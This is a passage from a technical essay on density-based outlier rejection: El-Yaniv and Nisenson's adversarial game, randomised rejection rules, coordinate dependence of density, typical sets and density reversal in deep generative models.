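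El-Yaniv and Nisenson's algorithm for learning the rule from data does not make this choice. They say that P has a "δ-jump" if the inputs with density at or below the cut-off hold more than δ of the mass. In that case, the algorithm is designed to refuse only the inputs strictly below the cut-off. Consider a histogram with three bins of equal width that hold 90, 7 and 3 percent of the data. At δ = 0.05, a core consists of the whole 3 percent bin and any two-sevenths of the 7 percent bin. The algorithm is designed to refuse only the 3 percent bin, which is 2 percentage points less than δ allows. For the uniform distribution, it is designed to refuse nothing inside the interval. The region it is designed to accept is Hyndman's highest density region.

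### What fails when P has atoms

If single points carry positive mass, there may be no set with mass exactly δ, and core_δ(P) is then empty. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with a budget of 0.1 and three possible inputs with probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, where no combination of these probabilities adds up to 0.1.

For finitely many inputs, a low-density rejection function is defined differently. It must be deterministic, stay within the budget, and never refuse an input while accepting a less likely one. Among the functions that meet these conditions, it refuses as much mass as possible. In the example, it refuses the input that has probability 0.06 and leaves 0.04 of the budget unused. Refusing the 0.09 input instead would use more of the budget, but the model would then accept the less likely 0.06 input. A model that may refuse at random can use the remaining 0.04 by also refusing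 the 0.09 input with probability 4/9.

*Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions* (O'Neill, 2022) reaches the same rule by choosing which inputs to accept. It looks for the smallest set of points that holds at least the required mass and breaks ties by taking the set with the most mass. In the example, two points are enough to hold 0.9, and the likeliest pair holds 0.94, so the model again refuses only the 0.06 input. With finitely many inputs, the two definitions always agree because both accept the likeliest inputs and as few of them as the budget allows. There can still be several solutions when inputs have equal probabilities.

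One of O'Neill's examples is a distribution of counts with two peaks, a mixture of three Poisson distributions with means 12, 28 and 40. The 90 percent region contains the counts from 7 to 17 and from 21 to 47. It leaves out 18 to 20, which lie in the dip between the peaks. The region holds 90.63 percent of the mass, so a model that refused to predict outside it would refuse 9.37 percent of inputs drawn from this distribution, rather than 10 percent.

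Even when a set with the right mass exists, the core may not be the sparse part of the distribution. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, set δ = 0.3. Only the pair with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has mass exactly 0.7. By definition, the core is the input with probability 0.3, so the model would accept the rarer input with probability 0.2. The exchange inequality does not rule this out, because no piece outside the core has the same mass as the piece inside it.

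Atoms also break the invariance under changes of zero volume. Suppose a call centre's log of waiting times records −1 for the 3 percent of calls in which the caller hangs up, and the other times follow an exponential distribution. The point −1 has zero length, yet adding it to a set raises the set's mass by 3 percentage points. If the designer computes the density from the ordinary calls alone, it is zero at −1, so the added step puts −1 in the rejection region. The model then refuses all the abandoned calls in addition to the share of calls the designer meant it to refuse.

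## When rejecting low-density inputs is the best rule

Low-density rejection uses the whole rejection budget to reject inputs outside the core. Whether this is wise depends on the outlier distribution Q, which the designer doesn't know. El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore set up a game between the designer, whom they call the learner, and an adversary, such as an intruder at a biometric lock, who chooses Q.

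### The game

The designer knows P and moves first, choosing a rejection function r with a false rejection rate of at most δ. The adversary sees r and picks Q from a set 𝒬 of allowed distributions. Write ρ(r, Q) for the share of inputs from Q that the rule refuses, so that the pass rate is 1 − ρ(r, Q). The designer wants ρ(r, Q) to be high and the adversary wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum. The designer's problem is

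max over r with ρ(r, P) ≤ δ of [ min over Q in 𝒬 of ρ(r, Q) ].

An optimal rule is therefore one with the best worst-case performance. Another rule may still do better on the outliers that actually occur.

Suppose there are N possible inputs, and input i has probability p_i under P and q_i under Q. Refusing input i adds p_i to the probability of refusing an input from P and q_i to the probability of refusing one from Q. If the adversary had to choose Q first, the designer would refuse the inputs with the highest ratio q_i/p_i until the probability of refusing an input from P reached its limit. This is the standard test between two known distributions. Low-density rejection ignores q_i and refuses the inputs with the lowest p_i.

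The two orders agree when Q is uniform, because q_i is then the same for every input. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same point about neural network detectors. If outliers are uniform in the space where the detector measures density, no score ranks inputs better than density. But a designer rarely knows that outliers are uniform, so El-Yaniv and Nisenson looked for weaker conditions.

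### When refusing the likelier input is better

In the earlier example, three inputs have probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and the budget is 0.1. A deterministic rule can refuse the first input or the second, but not both, and low-density rejection refuses the first. If the only allowed outlier distribution is Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), refusing the first input stops 1 percent of outliers and refusing the second stops 2 percent. Refusing the second is therefore better even though it is more probable, but neither choice stops many outliers. Refusing the second is also better whenever every allowed Q gives it more weight than the first by some fixed margin.

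The third input is the most common and has the highest return, 0.97/0.85, but a deterministic rule cannot refuse it without exceeding the budget. A randomised rule can refuse it with probability 0.1/0.85, or about 12 percent, which uses the whole budget and stops 11.4 percent of outliers.

With these numbers, the outlier distribution is even more concentrated on the common inputs than P is. El-Yaniv and Nisenson argue that a competent intruder would produce such a distribution. Someone who has spied on legitimate users knows which patterns open the lock and will imitate the most common ones. In the extreme case, the intruder always enters the most likely input, which low-density rejection always accepts. If that input's probability is within the budget, a rule that refused only that input would keep the intruder out. The jammed blood analyser that prints 0 for every patient also concentrates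 the outliers on one input, but by accident.

### Conditions under which low-density rejection is optimal

Call a rule monotone if it never refuses a likelier input with a higher probability than a less likely one. In symbols, p_j < p_k implies r(j) ≥ r(k). The first condition, Property A, guarantees that some monotone rule is optimal. It concerns any two inputs with p_j < p_k and any Q in 𝒬 with q_j < q_k. For each such case, 𝒬 must also contain a distribution Q′ that agrees with Q on all other inputs and satisfies

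q_j + q′_j ≥ q_k + q′_k.

Q and Q′ give the pair the same total probability, so the inequality is equivalent to q′_j ≥ q_k, and also to q′_k ≤ q_j. El-Yaniv and Nisenson wrote the condition in that form in the first version of this work, *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006). It means that if the adversary can favour the likelier of two inputs, they can also favour the rarer one at least as strongly.

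The set of all distributions has Property A. The set containing only the uniform distribution also has it, because q_j < q_k never occurs. The set containing only (0.01, 0.02, 0.97) lacks it, because the adversary cannot move weight from the second input to the first. A set containing only P also lacks it, unless P is uniform. If outliers follow P, refusing the input whose probability is 0.09 stops 9 percent of them, while refusing the one whose probability is 0.06 stops 6 percent.

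**Proof that a monotone rule suffices.** Suppose an optimal deterministic rule r is not monotone. Let j be the least likely input that it accepts. Then r refuses some likelier input k. Let r* be the rule that refuses j, accepts k, and is otherwise the same as r. Its false rejection rate is lower than that of r by p_k − p_j, so r* is within the budget.

Let Q be the worst allowed distribution for r*, and let s be the share of Q on the other inputs that both rules refuse. Then ρ(r*, Q) = s + q_j and ρ(r, Q) = s + q_k. If q_j ≥ q_k, r does no better than r* against Q. If q_j < q_k, Property A gives a Q′ with q′_k ≤ q_j, and r refuses only s + q′_k ≤ s + q_j of Q′. In both cases the worst case of r is no better than that of r*, so r* is also optimal. Repeating the swap at most N times produces a monotone rule.

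A monotone deterministic rule refuses every input whose probability is below some cut-off and accepts every input above it. It may accept some inputs exactly at the cut-off and refuse others. Property C deals with these ties by requiring that, whenever p_j = p_k and Q is in 𝒬, swapping q_j and q_k gives a distribution that is also in 𝒬.

**Proof that low-density rejection is then optimal.** Let r* be a low-density rejection function, which refuses as much mass as any monotone deterministic rule can within the budget. Let r be another monotone deterministic rule within the budget. The cut-off of r cannot be higher than that of r*, because r would then refuse more mass than r*. If it is lower, r* refuses everything that r refuses, so r* does at least as well against every Q.

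If the cut-offs are equal, r* refuses at least as many of the tied inputs as r does. We can therefore take the worst Q for r* and rearrange its weights among the tied inputs so that the ones r refuses receive weights Q had placed on inputs r* refuses. Property C allows this rearrangement. Since r refuses no more of the new distribution than r* refuses of Q, the worst case of r is no better than that of r*. Together with the previous result, this proves that low-density rejection is optimal among deterministic rules under Properties A and C.

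Without Property C, the choice between tied inputs can matter. El-Yaniv and Nisenson take five inputs with probabilities 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, again with a budget of 0.1. Low-density rejection refuses the first two inputs and one of the two tied at 0.05. If every allowed Q puts more weight on the third input than on the fourth, refusing the third is strictly better, but the designer cannot learn this from P.

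### The continuous version

When P has a density, regions take the place of single inputs. Let j and k be disjoint regions inside the support with equal mass, P(j) = P(k), and let j be at least as large, μ(j) ≥ μ(k). The average density on j is then no higher than on k. The continuous form of Property A requires that whenever an allowed Q has Q(j) < Q(k), there is an allowed Q′ with

Q(j) + Q′(j) ≥ Q(k) + Q′(k),

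and that Q′ gives the same mass as Q to every region that overlaps neither j nor k.

Under this condition, El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that low-density rejection is optimal among deterministic rules, whichever member m of core_δ(P) the designer uses. The proof uses one swap. Take an optimal rule that refuses exactly δ of P, and let it also refuse everything where the density is zero, which doesn't increase the mass it refuses. Let j be the part of m that this rule accepts, and k the part of the support outside m that it refuses. The rule and the core both refuse mass δ, so j and k have equal mass. By the exchange inequality, μ(j) ≥ μ(k).

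Refusing j instead of k turns the rule into low-density rejection. Comparing the worst cases before and after the swap works as it did for single inputs. The continuous version needs no separate Property C because its condition already covers regions of equal mass and equal size.

In the blood test, j could be the readings beyond 1.96 in either direction and k the readings between −0.063 and 0.063. Each holds 5 percent of patients. The theorem applies only if a fault that can put output in k could put at least as much in j, so it doesn't cover a machine that can only jam at 0.

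### An adversary without limits

The set of all distributions has Properties A and C, so low-density rejection is optimal against an adversary who can choose any Q, as is every other deterministic rule within the budget. When the budget is below 1, any such rule must accept some input that P produces, and the adversary can send that input every time, so the pass rate is 1.

Randomising helps the designer slightly. The average of r under P is at most δ, so at least one input has a refusal probability of δ or less. The adversary can send only that input and get a pass rate of at least 1 − δ. The designer can hold the pass rate to exactly 1 − δ by always refusing inputs that P never produces and refusing every other input with probability δ. At δ = 0.05, the pass rate is 95 percent.

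El-Yaniv and Nisenson add that keeping r, P or δ secret from the adversary doesn't improve the best guarantee. To get a useful guarantee, the designer has to assume something about which distributions the adversary can choose.

### Keeping outliers at a distance

Their assumption is that Q must differ from P by a minimum amount. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log₂(q_i/p_i),

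which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q puts weight on inputs that are rare under P. The adversary must choose a Q with D(Q‖P) ≥ Λ, where Λ is a fixed gap in bits.

If Q puts all its weight on input i, the divergence D(Q‖P) is log₂(1/p_i). With Λ = 3, the adversary can therefore send a single input repeatedly only if its probability under P is at most 1/8. In general, the constraint rules out an intruder who always sends the most common input, provided that input's probability is above 2^(−Λ). The reverse divergence, D(P‖Q), would not rule out this intruder, because it is infinite whenever Q omits an input that P produces, so the intruder would satisfy the constraint for every Λ.

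The set of distributions with D(Q‖P) ≥ Λ has Properties A and C, because moving all the weight from one input to a rarer one never reduces the divergence. Low-density rejection is therefore the best deterministic rule here. For randomised rules, the corresponding condition is Property B, which requires that whenever 0 < p_j ≤ p_k and q_j/p_j < q_k/p_k, there is an allowed Q′ that differs from Q only on j and k and has q′_j/p_j ≥ q′_k/p_k. In the investment analogy, the cheaper investment can always have at least as high a return as the other.

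Under Property B, some optimal randomised rule is monotone and treats equally likely inputs alike. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's proof takes two inputs that break this pattern and gives both the average of their refusal probabilities, weighted by p_j and p_k. The false rejection rate stays the same. The new rule refuses Q at least as often as the old one whenever the input the old rule refuses less often has the higher return under Q. For any other Q, Property B guarantees a Q′ with the same total weight on the pair. The new rule refuses Q and Q′ equally often, and the old rule refuses Q′ no more often than the new one does.

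#### Attacks on at most two inputs

The adversary still has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but only a few can be worst cases. Suppose the divergence constraint prevents the adversary from sending only the input that the rule refuses least often. Then an optimal attack has a divergence of exactly Λ, because if the constraint left any slack, the adversary could move a little weight onto that input and get more outliers through.

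An optimal attack therefore uses at most two inputs. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but it can also be shown geometrically. The distributions whose divergence from P is less than Λ form a strictly convex region, and an optimal attack lies on its boundary. If the attack used three inputs, the adversary could move along a tangent to that boundary in either direction. Both directions lead away from the region, and in at least one of them the rule refuses no more outliers than before. The new attack would be at least as good but have divergence greater than Λ, which is impossible because an optimal attack lies on the boundary.

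When an attack does use two inputs, one of them has probability below 2^(−Λ) and the other above it. The share q of the rare one is the solution of

q log₂(q/p_l) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/p_h) = Λ,

where p_l and p_h are the probabilities of the rare and the common input.

#### The linear program

The designer now has a finite problem. Group the inputs into K levels of equal probability, from rarest to most common. Level i contains |S_i| inputs, each with probability p(S_i), and the rule refuses each of them with probability r_i. Let w be the most common level that the adversary may attack alone, and let z be the share of outliers that the rule is certain to refuse. The program is to maximise z subject to

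- Σ |S_i| p(S_i) r_i = δ;
- 1 ≥ r_1 ≥ r_2 ≥ … ≥ r_K ≥ 0;
- r_w ≥ z;
- q r_l + (1 − q) r_h ≥ z for every pair of a rare level l and a common level h, with q from the equation above.

The solution is an optimal randomised rule, and its worst-case pass rate is 1 − z. If the adversary is allowed to send only the input that is refused least often, the program returns the biased coin, which is then optimal. The same analysis works for other measures of distance, including squared Euclidean distance.

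For the three inputs with probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, set δ = 0.1 and Λ = 3. The adversary may send either of the first two inputs alone, but not the third. An attack that mixes in the third input must put 0.869 of its weight on the first input, or 0.947 on the second. The constraints are therefore

0.06r_1 + 0.09r_2 + 0.85r_3 = 0.1, r_2 ≥ z, 0.869r_1 + 0.131r_3 ≥ z, 0.947r_2 + 0.053r_3 ≥ z.

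Refusing the third input uses a lot of the budget and barely helps, so r_3 = 0. The best use of the budget makes the two mixed attacks equally good for the adversary, which gives r_1 = 0.70, r_2 = 0.64 and z = 0.61. The pass rate is 39 percent, compared with 100 percent for every deterministic rule within the budget, because any such rule has to accept one of the two rare inputs.

With a wider gap of Λ = 3.8, the first input is the only one the adversary may send alone. Low-density rejection always refuses that input, so any attack must now put most of its weight on an input the rule refuses.

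| Rule | Worst-case pass rate, Λ = 3 | Worst-case pass rate, Λ = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, refusing everything with probability 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| Low-density rejection, refusing only the first input | 100% | 3.9% |
| Linear program | 39% | 2.4% |

At Λ = 3.8 the program always refuses the first input, the second with probability 0.37, and the third with probability below 0.01. This rule is close to low-density rejection, with the remaining 0.04 of the budget spread over the other inputs.

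### How much randomising gains

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared the worst-case pass rates of the best deterministic and randomised rules on distributions over 50 inputs, with δ = 0.05 and gaps of up to 12.5 bits. For each gap, they generated 50 target distributions with arbitrary probabilities and another 50 by dividing normal curves into 50 bins.

Neither kind of rule achieved much when the gap was small. As the gap widened, the randomised rules had a significantly lower pass rate than the deterministic rules, which caught up once the gap was very large. The normal distributions were harder to protect than the arbitrary ones, with plotted pass rates of around 40 percent or more even at the widest gaps. El-Yaniv and Nisenson report the same pattern for many other input counts and budgets.

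However, a gap does not guarantee a gain. In one of their examples, sixteen inputs have probability 0.05 each and one has probability 0.2. With δ = 0.2 and Λ = 3, the program returns the biased coin. Changing δ to anything between 0.001 and 0.999 made no difference. At Λ = 3.2 they found other solutions, but none had a lower pass rate.

These results follow from the equation for q. Under P, the sixteen rare inputs together hold 80 percent of the mass. At Λ = 3, the adversary can attack with about 75 percent on one rare input and 25 percent on the common one. Moving the budget towards the rare inputs would then lose more on the common input than it gained. At Λ = 3.2, the attack splits exactly 80 to 20, so moving the budget makes no difference. The program beats the coin only when Λ is above 3.2. At Λ = 4, refusing each rare input with probability 0.25 and never refusing the common one lowers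 the pass rate from 80 to 76 percent.

The designer can also fix the pass rate instead of the false rejection rate. A border authority might set the largest share of impostors it will let through, then try to reject as few genuine travellers as possible. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, apart from trivial cases, the same rules solve both problems. In the three-input example with Λ = 3, lowering the pass rate from 39 to 20 percent raises the false rejection rate from 10 to 13.1 percent.

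### What the results take for granted

The designer in this game knows P exactly. Someone who must learn P from a sample can't do better, so the linear program's pass rate is a lower bound on theirs, though a rule based on an estimate of P may not come close to it. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give a learning algorithm for low-density rejection, but leave randomised rules learned from finite samples to later work.

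#### Randomised refusal in use

A randomised rule protects the designer only if the adversary cannot predict each draw. The adversary can know that the rule refuses an input with probability 0.64, as long as it does not know whether the rule will refuse that input this time. If the adversary knew the draws in advance, the rule would be deterministic from its point of view. In the three-input example with Λ = 3, the pass rate would then return to 100 percent whenever the draw meant that a rare input would be accepted.

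The rule is also weak against repeated attempts, which El-Yaniv and Nisenson's analysis of a single decision does not cover. If an intruder facing the 39 percent rule can try three times, with a fresh random draw each time, at least one attempt succeeds 77 percent of the time. The designer could prevent this by making one secret draw and keeping it, but the budget would then hold only on average. One way to implement the rule is to refuse both rare inputs with probability 0.64, only the first with probability 0.06, and neither with probability 0.30. Depending on the draw, the system would refuse 15, 6 or 0 percent of genuine users for as long as it stayed in force. A further objection in medicine is that two patients with identical readings could get different treatment for no reason a doctor could give them.

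Even so, later work on other adversarial problems supports the case for randomising. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studies attackers who alter an input slightly to make a classifier err. It proves that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria always exist when both the attacker and the defender may randomise. These attackers start from familiar inputs, so the theorems do not directly apply to an adversary who chooses Q.

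*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) is closer to El-Yaniv and Nisenson's setting. In the paper, the defender commits to a random strategy and hides the realised choice from the attacker. An equilibrium exists, but finding the best strategy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on all large networks. The single-class game is much easier, because a program with K levels needs at most about K²/4 constraints for the two-input attacks.

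Other researchers have changed what the players observe and what an attack costs. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), the defender sees n samples from the same source before deciding, and the attacker's cost depends on the distribution it chooses. El-Yaniv and Nisenson had expected several observations to help, since a single input gives little information about its source. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) also lets the defender randomise. Under its assumptions, the attacker has a strategy that is best whatever the defender does (a dominant strategy), whereas the best attack in the single-class game depends on r.

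Researchers in novelty detection have used the randomised rules less. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) cite the first version of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's work among papers that estimate a density level set, although that version recommends randomising in general.

#### Knowing what the adversary can do

The gap Λ is harder to justify than knowledge of P because it is an assumption about Q. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest measuring it where possible. A maker of biometric locks could compare many people's data and might find, say, that 99.9 percent of the population are at least 10 bits away from any given user. A designer with a few examples of outliers could use them to estimate a bound. But measuring ordinary people does not show how closely a determined impostor, the person the lock is meant to stop, could imitate the user.

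Assuming the wrong gap can greatly increase the pass rate. Suppose the designer in the three-input example assumes a gap of 3.8 bits and uses the rule with a guaranteed pass rate of 2.4 percent for that gap. If the adversary only has to keep a gap of 3 bits, they can attack mainly with the second input and raise the pass rate to 65 percent.

*RODEO* (2025) shows a similar dependence in a method that trains a detector on artificial outliers. In its simplified theoretical model, familiar inputs and outliers form separate clusters. If the artificial outliers all lie in one direction and the real outliers are far from them, the detector's error can rise to 50 percent. If the artificial outliers instead surround the familiar inputs at a fixed distance, the worst-case error falls to zero, but this guarantee again requires real outliers to be some distance from the familiar data.

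The gap in bits also depends on how finely the system records its inputs. If the laboratory rounds blood-test readings to the nearest 0.1, the most common reading has a probability of about 0.04, and a machine jammed at that reading is 4.6 bits from P. If it rounds to the nearest 0.01, the same machine is 8 bits from P. Requiring a gap of 6 bits therefore excludes the jammed machine under the coarser rounding but allows it under the finer one, where the best randomised rule is the biased coin. With unrounded readings, a machine jammed at any single value meets any finite requirement. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove their continuous theorem only for deterministic rules and leave the randomised game on continuous inputs open.

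## What counts as volume, and what it assumes about outliers

Rejecting low-density inputs is optimal when outliers are uniform. If outliers are spread evenly over a bounded region that contains every accepted input, the fraction of outliers accepted is the accepted set's volume divided by the region's. Among all sets that hold a share α of P, choosing the smallest therefore means accepting the smallest fraction of outliers.

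If outliers come from any other known distribution Q, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test refuses the inputs with the lowest density ratio p(x)/q(x). The best accepted region is still a minimum-volume set, but Q has to be the measure of volume, because a region G accepts a fraction Q(G) of the outliers.

For example, suppose a faulty machine adds 3 to every blood-test reading. Its output has mean 3, and the ratio p/q falls steadily as readings rise, so the best rule accepts every reading below 1.645. This region is infinitely long but contains only 8.8 percent of the faulty readings, while the shortest interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, contains 14.9 percent.

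El-Yaniv and Nisenson's Property A is a weaker assumption than evenly spread outliers, but a designer who defends the smallest region as the most powerful test assumes that outliers follow μ. In *Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation*, Meeds (2005) presents a method for choosing among novelty detectors of different types without any examples of outliers. The method keeps the detectors whose estimated false rejection rate is close to the target, then picks the one whose accepted region has the smallest volume. To justify that choice, Meeds explicitly assumes that outliers are uniformly distributed in a bounded part of the input space that also contains the normal data.

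Meeds measures every region in the original input space, even if the detector works in another space, so that the volumes are comparable. This does not explain why the original space is the right one to use.

### The same data in different coordinates

If waiting times follow a standard exponential distribution and α = 0.95, the smallest region is the interval from 0 to 3.00. An analyst might instead record the logarithm of each waiting time and measure length on that scale. The density of log x is x e^(−x), which is small for both very short and very long waits, so the smallest region runs from 0.042 to 4.77 in the original units. On the log scale, a wait of 0.001 is no longer acceptable but a wait of 4 is.

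Both regions hold 95 percent of the waiting times. Which one is better depends on the outliers:

| Accepted waiting times | Length in x | Length in log x | Pass rate, outliers even in x from 0 to 100 | Pass rate, outliers even in log x from 0.0001 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.00 | 3.00 | Unlimited | 3.0% | 56% |
| 0.042 to 4.77 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 4.7% | 26% |

Outliers spread evenly in log x are equally common in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. Unit errors, such as milliseconds entered as seconds, might look more like this than like an even spread from 0 to 100.

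In general, let z = f(x) be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and let J(x) be its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. The density in the new coordinates is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |J(x)|.

Changing coordinates doesn't change a region's mass, because the same inputs fall in it. But the smallest region in z contains the inputs for which p_X(x)/|J(x)| is above some threshold. This is the same as measuring size in x with a reference measure that weights each small volume by |J(x)|. For z = log x, J(x) is 1/x, so the reference measure gives very short waits a lot of volume. If J is constant, as in a change of units, the region stays the same.

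### Le Lan and Dinh's argument against density

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this dependence on coordinates into a general objection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether something is an outlier depends on the thing itself, such as the patient or the photographed object, and not on the format of the record.
2. A continuous, invertible change of format loses no information about the thing.
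3. So with unlimited data and computing power, a method should flag the same things in every such format.
4. Methods based on density flag different things in different formats, even when they use the exact density of P.

They conclude that density alone cannot determine what counts as an outlier, and that users of these methods rely on unstated assumptions.

The requirement that the answer stay the same when the data format changes comes from an analogy with classification. A perfect classifier for bitmap images is also perfect for another format if it first converts each image to a bitmap. Format can matter when data are limited, but its influence should vanish as the amount of data grows.

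Three constructions support the claim about density, and the mildest makes the density flat. For example, u = 1 − e^(−x) maps exponentially distributed waiting times to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where every input has density 1 and none looks unusual. A similar map exists in any number of dimensions if P has positive density on a convex region.

Their Proposition 1 states that for any continuous score s(x) that never drops below some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals its score. The map leaves all coordinates alone except the last, which it stretches by the factor p(x)/s(x), so the Jacobian formula gives a new density of exactly s(x). Someone could use this to make a detector accept or refuse almost anything without changing the model of P.

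In two or more dimensions, fixing the distribution in advance, for example by requiring coordinates in which the data are standard normal, still doesn't determine which points have low density. Proposition 2 shows that for any two points, some invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map rotates points around the midpoint of the two, by an angle that shrinks with distance from it.

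Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that uses ordinary colour values instead of coordinates chosen to defeat a detector. They draw 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a volume a thousand times larger than that of the white pixels, so the two have about the same density. A density threshold can flag only the grey pixels, although a person looking at the image would pick out the white ones. The example is less damaging to the case for density thresholds than it seems, because the grey pixels are about ten times rarer than the white ones.

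#### Replies

A designer can accept this argument and choose the reference measure μ deliberately. If a call centre cares about minutes, it can measure length in minutes even after an analyst converts the data to logarithms. The selected region is then the same in every format. It can change with the format if the designer instead uses ordinary volume in whatever coordinates the data arrive in.

Le Lan and Dinh favour a version of this reply, scoring inputs by the ratio of p to a background density. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian, so the ratio stays the same. They cite Bishop, an early advocate of density thresholds for neural networks, who interpreted an ordinary density score as such a ratio with a uniform background. For the background, other researchers have used P blurred with noise, a broader collection of data that includes P, or the distribution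 implied by a file compressor. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that each of these backgrounds is a guess about the outliers.

Zhang and colleagues reply that no invertible map can move an input from outside the support of P to inside it, so outliers that fall only where P has zero density stay detectable in every format. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that outliers fall only there. Adding even a little Gaussian noise to either of two image collections makes its density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap.

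A third option is to measure density in the internal features of a trained network, where distances may reflect meaning better than distances between pixel values do. Le Lan and Dinh point out that their constructions also apply to learned features, even if these contain only relevant information. The choice of features is therefore another assumption about outliers, but a designer can test it on examples.

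Inputs from a finite list have probabilities rather than densities, and an invertible relabelling leaves those probabilities unchanged. But the probabilities still depend on a choice about which inputs count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of choosing how to split text into tokens, and the same problem arises when rounding blood-test readings.

Zhang and colleagues want designers to specify the outliers. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) similarly hold, in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, that a detection method can be justified in theory only after someone has defined what it should detect.

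### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

The choice of volume has a surprising effect in high dimensions. If an instrument has 1,000 channels whose values are independent and standard normal, the density of its readings is highest at the origin, where every channel is zero, and falls with distance from it. Yet 95 percent of the readings lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin, close to √1000, or 31.6.

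The density at the origin is e^500, or about 10^217, times the density at a distance of 31.6. But the volume at distance r grows like r^999, so very little volume lies near the origin. The mass at distance r is proportional to r^999 e^(−r²/2), which peaks near 31.6.

The typical set, an idea from information theory, leaves out the middle. It consists of inputs whose density is close to what one expects from P:

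| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy of P, the average of −log p(x) over inputs from P, and ε is a tolerance. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions this reduces to |r² − d| ≤ 2ε, a shell around radius √d. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, uses a version that divides by the number of coordinates. A typical reading then has a value of 1.42 per channel. The origin has a value of 0.92, so it is atypical because its density is too high.

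At α = 0.95, the minimum-volume set is a ball of radius 32.8, and the typical set with the same mass is a shell from 30.2 to 33.0. The shell has about 400 times the volume of the ball despite the hole in its middle, because in 1,000 dimensions nearly all the volume lies near the outer edge. The minimum-volume set includes the middle because doing so adds almost no volume.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) mention in a footnote to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the typical set is not the smallest high-probability set, but that its size is of the same order. Information theorists compare sizes on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 400 is small. In about 1,000 dimensions, stretching each coordinate by 0.6 percent would multiply the volume by that much.

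The ball and the shell suit different outliers. If a fault shrinks every reading by 10 percent, which puts the output near radius 28.5, the ball accepts almost all of these outputs and the shell accepts about 0.3 percent. If the fault enlarges every reading by 10 percent, the ball accepts 0.5 percent and the shell 1.0 percent. Evenly spread outliers would almost never land near the origin, so ordinary volume gives no reason to exclude that region, even though a broken instrument that outputs all zeros would land exactly at the origin.

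The difference here also comes from the choice of coordinates. If the designer describes each reading only by its radius and measures volume as length along the radius, the shortest interval with 95 percent of the mass runs from about 30.2 to 33.0 and excludes the origin. Le Lan and Dinh show the effect by plotting a three-dimensional Gaussian in both coordinate systems.

Zhang and colleagues object that wanting to refuse unfamiliar inputs is no particular reason to use the typical set. Their example is a run of biased coin flips, each with a 75 percent chance of heads. In 100 flips, typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the all-heads sequence is atypical, even though it is 3^25 (about 850 billion) times likelier than any one sequence with exactly 75. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set with the same number of members and slightly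 more probability, but a detector using the new set would refuse an ordinary sequence. The typical set is special because its members are nearly equally likely, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need this property.

### Higher density for unfamiliar images

The problem became prominent when researchers tried density thresholds on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A normalizing flow is a network that maps images invertibly to Gaussian noise and uses the Jacobian formula to calculate each image's density. They then gave the model images of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

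They reported density in bits per dimension, the average of −log₂ p per pixel value, so a lower number means a higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Images of a single constant colour scored better still, at 0.589. The same reversal appeared in two other types of generative model. Averaging five Glow models did not remove it, and neither would stopping the training early. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

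#### Explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the reversal to differences in contrast. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the training distribution, like the readings from the instrument with the 10 percent fault. Making any image greyer raised its density. Their derivation is a local approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicted which other pairs of datasets would show the reversal.

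A later explanation uses an identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For a perfect model, the average log-density of familiar inputs minus that of outliers is

D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

The divergence D(Q‖P) is never negative, but the difference in entropy can outweigh it when outliers are less varied than familiar inputs. For the shrunken instrument readings, the divergence is 10.4 and the entropy difference is −105.4, in natural logarithms. The outliers' average log-density is therefore 95 higher than that of familiar inputs, even though the model is exactly right.

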